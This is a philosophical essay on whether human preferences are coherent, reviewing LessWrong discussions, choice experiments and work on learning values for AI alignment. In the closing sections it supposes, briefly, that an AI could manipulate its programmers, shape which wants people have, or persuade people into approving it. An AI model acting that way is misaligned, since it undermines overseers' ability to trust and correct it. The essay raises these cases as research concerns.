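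His other doubt comes from Pascal's Mugging. A stranger threatens to take away a zillion units of utility unless you pay him $5. The chance that he can do it is minuscule, but if the threatened loss is large enough, multiplying it by that chance still gives an expected loss greater than the loss of $5. Yvain thinks he has to give up one of three beliefs: that multiplication works, that he shouldn't pay, or that he should always be consistent. The last seems weakest to him.

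One reader asked why any belief has to go if consistency is optional. This seems a good objection, since the three beliefs are only a problem for someone who minds that they conflict. Another reader thought that people who refuse to pay are betting that there is a better, consistent rule that nobody has found yet. This more naturally describes what most of us would be doing. Still, following the sums is a real danger. A reader's friend once tried a friendly version on a stranger, promising him $50,000 the next morning in return for $5 now. The stranger nearly handed over the $5, even though he needed it to get home.

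None of this affects Bob much, because nobody is offering him bets on prison sentences. He revises his answers because he would hate to be prejudiced, and someone who cared less about that might not revise them. So consistency matters to Bob because it is one of the things he wants, which is roughly how Yvain treats it. In that case, "equilibrium" can only mean that a person who has thought about their tendencies has no wish to change them further, even if some still conflict.

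### Hard cases for the proposal

One reader objected that some preferences never show up as tendencies, because people may never have had the choice or may not have been ready to find the right answer. Someone else suggested counting tendencies to want things as well as tendencies to do them. The first reader replied that such a loose concept explains nothing.

Treating preferences as tendencies works fairly well for people who never get to choose. A glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile, and a woman who has never been allowed to vote may still have a tendency to vote a certain way. A person who isn't ready to choose well is a harder case. If she would choose wrongly today and realize it only after years of thought, her present tendencies don't include the preference we want to attribute to her.

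The reader who had asked about the word "tendency" raised another case. Suppose he slaps himself by reflex whenever he sees red. He decides on reflection that he shouldn't, but he can't get rid of the reflex. The tendency has survived reflection, but surely he doesn't prefer to slap himself. Yvain can agree, because the reader doesn't approve of the reflex. But this means that approval, rather than behavior, makes something a preference. Approval is a judgment about what to do, much like the intuitions that Rawls starts from. Yvain chose "tendency" to avoid assuming that beliefs exist, and it is hard to see how he could explain approval without something much like a belief.

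The result may also depend on where reflection starts. Bob could give the bigger theft the longer sentence by raising the manager's to twenty years, or by leaving it at five and cutting the homeless man's to one. His choice may depend on which number he happens to treat as fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls accepted that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the initial judgments or the course of reflection may affect the outcome. The encyclopedia also cites Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), who found that the order and framing of questions affected even professional philosophers, and that reflection didn't reduce the effect.

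There is a further confusion about how long the equilibrium is supposed to last. One LessWrong reader realized that he had been misreading posts for this reason. Philosophers usually mean a temporary state, which a new argument can upset. Others on LessWrong, such as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, mean a final one, which a person would reach after considering every possible moral argument. The reader pointed out that nobody knows whether the final state exists. A person might have several, depending on the order of the arguments, or might go round in circles forever. (Rawls's ideal is fairly close to the final sense, since he would have us consider all plausible principles and the arguments for them, but he doubted that anyone could get that far.)

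Yvain means the temporary equilibrium, since he writes of tendencies "currently" in equilibrium and of a person's "current state". This makes his proposal usable, because Bob can reach a temporary equilibrium in an afternoon. But a good argument could change his preference by the next afternoon. The preference is stable across situations but may not be stable over time, so it is weaker than the goal Yvain asked of the robot. It also doesn't help the woman who needs years to find her answer, because she needs the final equilibrium, which she may not have.

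### Whether to negotiate with the unconscious

If approval decides what counts as a preference, it matters which part of a person does the approving. Yvain had taken a side on this in 2009, in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, a post about akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. In one example, a drunk loses his wife and children and says he wishes he could stop drinking. Under what Yvain calls the Naive Theory, he really wants to stop, but his unconscious mind takes control of his actions. Under the Cynic's Theory, he really prefers whiskey to his family, and his conscious mind produces regret because people are kinder to a drunk who is sorry.

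Yvain argues that these are the same theory. In both, the unconscious mind determines what the man does and the conscious mind determines what he says, and they differ only over which mind to call real. He notes that even the phrase "revealed preference" is biased toward the unconscious, since it suggests that buying something corrects a false belief about what one wanted. He sympathizes with the conscious mind because it is potentially rational, is informed by morality and has experiences. The unconscious has none of these advantages, so he sees no reason to care about its preferences.

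Robin Hanson objected. His *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* also compares the conscious mind to a public relations department, which finds high-minded stories for what the company does for profit. People who notice this about themselves can try harder to live up to their ideals, or admit that they care less about them than they thought. Hanson thinks trying harder mostly adds a few more layers of self-deception. In his comment on Yvain's post, he said he had never claimed that the unconscious was right and the conscious wrong. He wanted a peaceful compromise between the conflicting parts of a person, while the people he had argued with favored "vigilant internal war".

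Yvain returned to the dispute in 2011, under the heading "No negotiation with unconscious". One rule of negotiation, he writes, is to negotiate only with intelligent beings. Offering tornadoes fake villages to destroy wouldn't make them spare the real ones. The unconscious wouldn't keep a deal either, because it only seeks reward and avoids punishment. This doesn't mean that we should always suppress it. Foresters let some fires burn for a practical reason rather than out of fairness to the fire, since putting out every small fire leaves fuel for a huge one.

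One reader said he had made bargains with himself that worked, though he had sometimes got away with breaking them. Another argued that most unconscious goals are a person's own, since people either also hold them consciously, like staying alive, or adopted them earlier in life because they seemed worth having. Yvain was willing to believe that working with the unconscious could help him reach his conscious goals, but he denied that he owed it anything, as he might owe a friend. So in practice his position is fairly close to Hanson's.

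Yvain's refusal to negotiate also fits badly with reflective equilibrium. As another reader observed, people often build an ethical theory, find that it leads to a conclusion that feels terrible, and change the theory. That feeling comes from the unconscious, and Rawls's method allows it to prevail, since principles can give way to judgments as well as the reverse. If Bob settled every conflict in favor of the principles he can state, he would just be applying them. Reflective equilibrium requires him to consider his gut feelings and sometimes defer to them, which is a good part of what Hanson was asking for. But if the drunk rejects his taste for whiskey on reflection, Yvain would give that taste no weight, while Hanson would presumably still look for a compromise.

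## Coherent utility functions and learning what people value

In 2011, a common plan on LessWrong for making a powerful AI safe was to have it learn what people prefer and then do that. The plan is easiest to state if each person has a utility function, so Yvain's doubts about such functions are relevant to it.

### When choices fit a utility function

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a utility function can describe someone's preferences. Their theorem is about lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four conditions:

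- Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- If they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
- If they prefer A to B and B to C, there is some mixture of A and C that they like exactly as much as B.
- If they prefer A to B, they also prefer a 30 percent chance of A to a 30 percent chance of B when the other 70 percent is the same in both cases, and likewise for any other chance above zero.

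If someone meets all four conditions, there is a utility function such that they always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. The third condition lets us assign the utilities. For the woman with the umbrella, we can give 10 to being dry with free hands and 0 to getting soaked. If she likes carrying the umbrella exactly as much as an 80 percent chance of the first and a 20 percent chance of the second, carrying it gets 8. We could double all her numbers, or add five to each, without changing any of her choices, so we can't use them to judge whether she minds rain more than her neighbor does. The theorem also doesn't imply that anyone calculates these numbers, or that real people meet the conditions.

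Finding a function that fits what someone has already done is much easier. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. This person may like apples more, but we could also assign a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases and zero to everything else. A function like this would also fit a stone rolling downhill, or the blue-minimizing robot, even when it shoots at holograms. The shopper's function doesn't predict what they will buy tomorrow, and we could have built one just as easily if they had bought only pears. So finding a function that fits a person's past behavior is no evidence that they have a goal.

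The theorem's conditions rule out behavior only once we decide which outcomes count as the same. Suppose a man pays a penny to swap his apple for an orange, another to swap the orange for a pear, and a third to get the apple back. He seems to violate the second condition. But if an apple after a pear is a different outcome from an apple at the start, he may just like variety. Yvain's argument about death is therefore compatible with some utility function fitting a man who flees a fire and ignores cryonics. Yvain denies that the man has a compact function, with a single term for death, that guides his decisions in both situations.

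### Two experiments on consistency

Around 1970, psychologists found that people would choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott report in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics".

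In one of their pairs, the safe bet gave 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and otherwise lost $1. The long shot gave 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and otherwise lost $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Participants chose between the bets in each pair, and separately named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. When they played for real money, people who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher about 70 percent of the time. People who had chosen the long shot priced the safe bet higher only about 13 percent of the time. The first figure was lower, at 56 percent, in a group whose answers didn't affect their pay, so the reversals weren't due to people not bothering to think.

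According to Collins and James (2015), the effect survived the variations in method that Grether and Plott tried, though Cox and Grether made it less common in 1996. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) traces it mainly to people overpricing long shots. A price is an amount of money, so people give the size of the prize more weight when they set a price than when they choose.

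This is good evidence for Yvain's view. If people looked up a stored ranking of the two bets, it shouldn't matter whether we ask them to choose or to name a price. They seem to have one tendency when choosing and another when pricing, much as Bob has one for the homeless man and another for the hedge fund manager. The two tendencies are related in a predictable way, though, which suggests a theory of them could be fairly short.

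People looked more consistent in a larger experiment, published in 2014 by the economists Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman. In it, 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 decisions online. Each time, they divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one of them, picked at random with equal chances, would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed between decisions. A participant contradicted herself if, for example, she chose division A when she could have afforded division B, and later chose B when she could have afforded A with money to spare.

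The researchers scored each person from zero to one, where one means that some sensible utility function fits all 25 choices. The average was about 0.88, which roughly means that we would have to ignore differences of up to 12 percent of the budget to remove the contradictions. Simulated participants who chose at random scored much lower. People whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, so the score probably measures something that affects decisions outside the experiment.

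This doesn't refute Yvain, because everyone faced the same kind of question 25 times, and he expects people to have steady tendencies within one situation. The test is also weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, since it doesn't check the fourth condition. Someone who always put equal amounts in both accounts would get a perfect score of 1 without thinking about the exchange rate. But the result counts against the idea that people have a separate learned reaction for each case, because most participants had presumably never seen these budgets before, and their choices still fit together fairly well.

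### What eliminativism can tell an AI's designers

A reader of "Secrets of the Eliminati" objected that eliminativism may help us predict people but doesn't tell us how to act and doesn't answer the question "What utility function should we give the FAI?" FAI stands for Friendly AI, LessWrong's term at the time for a powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity.

Someone replied that evolutionary psychology doesn't answer that question either, but it has ruled out some bad answers. People once thought they helped their neighbors because of a universal moral law that every mind could perceive. Anyone who believes this might tell an AI to find the law and follow it, and evolutionary psychology gives good reasons not to. Similarly, if human preferences "don't really exist in a coherent way", the designers of an AI that is supposed to satisfy them need to know. The person who replied was less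 sure of eliminativism than of evolutionary psychology, and doubted that serious researchers expected the plan to be so easy anyway. I think the reply is right, but it doesn't tell designers what to do instead.

The LessWrong user Vaniver thought evolutionary psychology alone made the plan look dodgy. He expected that if he told an FAI to make him do what he wants, it would ask, "which you?" He enjoys food, dislikes exercise and likes the social rewards of being attractive, and he didn't see how an AI could resolve that conflict more easily than he could.

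Another user, TimFreeman, answered that people talk about preferences all the time and reason usefully about them, so an AI could too. He compared the concept to "my left hand", which makes sense to talk about even though blood flows in and out of it, flakes of skin fall off and its boundaries are inexact. He also thought Vaniver was asking too much. If Vaniver is torn between eating and staying thin, and the AI helps him do either, he can't complain that it did the wrong thing. Better still, the AI could invent a drug that let him do both, and learn about his preferences from whether he took it.

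Vaniver replied that whether to take the drug would become a new conflict. For example, an AI might notice that part of him enjoys pleasure and offer to stimulate his brain directly. He might refuse on principle, and then be so tempted that he wished it had never offered.

TimFreeman is right that a concept can be useful without being exact. But a hand is vague only at its edges, and we find the same hand whether we look at it or touch it. Grether and Plott's participants gave opposite answers about which bet they valued more, depending on how they were asked. Comparing preferences to hands works better for preferences that stay the same however we ask, such as not wanting one's family to be tortured. An AI that respected only those preferences would still avoid some terrible mistakes.

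Vaniver later suggested that wants might not exist until something prompts them. Suppose an AI asks Alice and Bob how to divide a cookie. Alice, who cares about getting her way, decides the whole cookie is hers and is ready to throw a tantrum. If the AI instead asks each of them privately what they would like in their own cookie, both are happy, and neither notices they got only half the dough. An AI that understood this could choose which wants people would have. TimFreeman said an AI can't do what people want without modeling them as wanting something, and that he would welcome a better alternative.

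### Why behavior alone does not reveal a goal

Another reader asked whether we could watch people play Connect Four perfectly and work out that the aim is to get four discs in a row. If so, we could test other behavior for hidden goals. If not, a program might be pursuing a goal even if no line of its code specifies one.

One person suggested going through all possible goals, from the simplest up, to see which would produce the observed moves. Someone else noticed that every game that isn't a draw ends as soon as a player gets four in a row. This shows that four in a row ends the game, but not whether that player has won or lost.

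We can settle that if we know that the players are good, because good players will try to get four in a row if it wins and avoid it if it loses. But people rarely play perfectly, as a third reader pointed out. Suppose we watch a woman who loses every game. Several accounts of her fit all of her moves:

| What she wants | How she picks her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Badly |
| To lose | Well |
| Nothing | By habit, whatever the result |
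| To make exactly these moves | Well |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the same problem affects any attempt to learn what people want from what they do. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behavior and includes all the person's biases. We observe only the resulting behavior, p(R). Behavior alone can't rule out any reward function, because for any behavior there is a possible planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behavior regardless.

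Scientists usually handle such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, as the reader who wanted to start with the simplest goals did. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward function. Any correct pair lets us work out the behavior, so it can't be much simpler than the behavior. The account in which the woman wants nothing is close to this minimum, since it consists of her moves and an instruction to make them. A realistic account has to describe both what she wants and how she falls short, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue takes a longer program.

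There is a further difficulty. We can reverse the reward function and also reverse the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever we give it. The two changes cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The new pair is about as simple as the old one, but an AI that used it would try to give people the opposite of what they want.

These results depend somewhat on the programming language, since we could invent one in which the realistic account is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the results hold for any reasonable language, though there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". They also assume that the AI can already predict everything the person will do, which makes the result stronger because more observation wouldn't help. Dennett's defense of goals, that they help us predict people, doesn't help either, since a woman who is trying to win but plays badly makes the same moves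 as one who is trying to lose and does it well.

In Yvain's terms, the woman who wants nothing and plays by habit is a behavior-executor. Someone who strictly preferred simpler explanations would therefore call people behavior-executors even if those people had goals. So Yvain can't conclude that people have no goals just because this explains their behavior more simply.

To get further, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's goals or rationality that we can't learn from behavior alone. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but sometimes slip. The probability of choosing an option c is usually taken to be proportional to exp(β × EU(c)), where EU(c) is its expected utility. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it rises, they choose the best option more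 reliably. But if the woman loses every time, an AI that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she wants to lose, even if she wants to win and is bad at it.

We make better assumptions about one another every day. *Figuring out what Alice wants* notes that people often agree that someone is angry, or that being drunk makes people less rational, because they have very similar models of each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI could assume people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. It could then count a decision someone thought about for a week as better evidence than one they made in a second. This seems sensible to me, but it is a judgment about which decisions represent the person, like Yvain's choice to side with the tendencies people endorse.

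### Whether reflection would leave simple values

Later in July 2011, Wei Dai drew on Yvain's series to question Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human values are complex because evolution gave us many separate drives that no short rule can summarize. If our real values are the ones we would endorse in reflective equilibrium, Wei Dai wrote, most of this complexity might be mere behavior that we would discard. A person might then work out their values and write them directly into an AI, instead of having it learn them.

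One reader doubted that anyone would discard their sympathy for other people or their dislike of boredom. Wei Dai thought he might. The only reason he could find for not wanting a future in which everyone happily did the same thing forever was an aversion to things that are too easy. That aversion probably came from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he didn't want to base his real preferences on that. He also thought that, because we have to create preferences out of our intuitions, we need a reason to include each intuition, rather than a reason to leave it out as the reader had assumed.

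Another reply was that we should expect complexity unless we have strong evidence against it. The brain holds a huge amount of information, and it would be as odd for all of it to amount to a simple rule as for the air in a room to gather in one corner. Wei Dai answered that much of the information may be irrelevant. Some people with Tourette's syndrome, for example, curse involuntarily, which tells us little about what they value. A third reader pointed out that even utilitarianism, which looks simple, requires a utilitarian to decide what counts as a pleasure, how to treat infinite populations and whether to care about the total or the average.

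I find Wei Dai's argument convincing as an objection to Yudkowsky's, since complicated drives needn't lead to complicated values, but it gives us little reason to expect simple ones. Whether our values end up simple or complicated depends on whether we keep an intuition by default or only if we find a reason to, and Yvain's account of reflection leaves that open.

### A robot that revises its goal

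Reflection could also make a goal more complicated. In *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* (2021), Stuart Armstrong asks what would change if Yvain's robot had learned its behavior from rewards for destroying blue objects. The robot would then look like a badly designed utility-maximizer. Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when the concepts in a goal break down in new situations, as "blue object" does when the robot meets a hologram.

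Armstrong imagines a robot that handles this better. It notices that most of the blue things it destroys are cancer cells, that some cancer cells aren't blue, and that it gets less reward if it fires too hard. It guesses that "destroy blue things" is a rough version of "destroy cancer cells", acts cautiously while it is unsure, and asks its programmers. Eventually it learns that their answers are biased and has to imagine what they would say if they were less biased. Once it is clever enough to manipulate them, it learns nothing new from their answers and becomes permanently cautious about its goal.

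Armstrong stresses that a robot wouldn't do any of this unless someone designed it to, and he offers no working design. His story is still a useful contrast with Yvain's. Yvain's robot can't revise its goal because it has only a program, while Armstrong's treats its reward as evidence of what its makers wanted. People who reflect on their own tendencies have a harder task because they have no equivalent of the surgeons to ask.

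### Preferences in recent alignment research

Many current methods still learn from preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 percent did not define or describe values, 82 percent used preferences in place of values, and 87 percent used some form of utility maximization. These figures probably exaggerate how common the approach is, because the researchers found the papers by searching for citations of four well-known works on training AI systems, mostly with human feedback, and papers on that subject could hardly avoid preferences.

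Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to this approach partly because people don't always have a preference to learn. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may not prefer either. They needn't be indifferent, since a slightly higher salary abroad might not settle the matter. Such a person violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's first condition. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, people judge the options by separate values, such as freedom and security, then weigh these against each other if they can before deciding. So people work out their preferences from their reasons, often at the moment of choice.

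This is consistent with Yvain's view that there may be no stored ranking, but it explains more than a list of tendencies does. If we know that the emigrant cares about freedom and why, we can guess what they would think of a country they have never considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI should follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. The AI then doesn't need a complete utility function, though people will disagree about the standards too.

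Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, are more concerned with how an AI changes what people want, as in Vaniver's story about the cookie. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values, and argue that all four change over time and through interaction with technology. Since an AI can't avoid influencing these preferences, they propose limits on its influence, including that it shouldn't create too much conflict between a person's wants and their deeper commitments, and that the person should approve, at the end, of how things went.

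The second limit is close to Yvain's idea of preferences that survive reflection. Its obvious weakness is that, by the end, the AI has helped to shape the person judging it, so a sufficiently persuasive AI could pass by talking people into approving. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation. But to tell manipulation from honest argument, we need to know which changes the person would accept before the AI makes them, and people may have no settled answer to that either.
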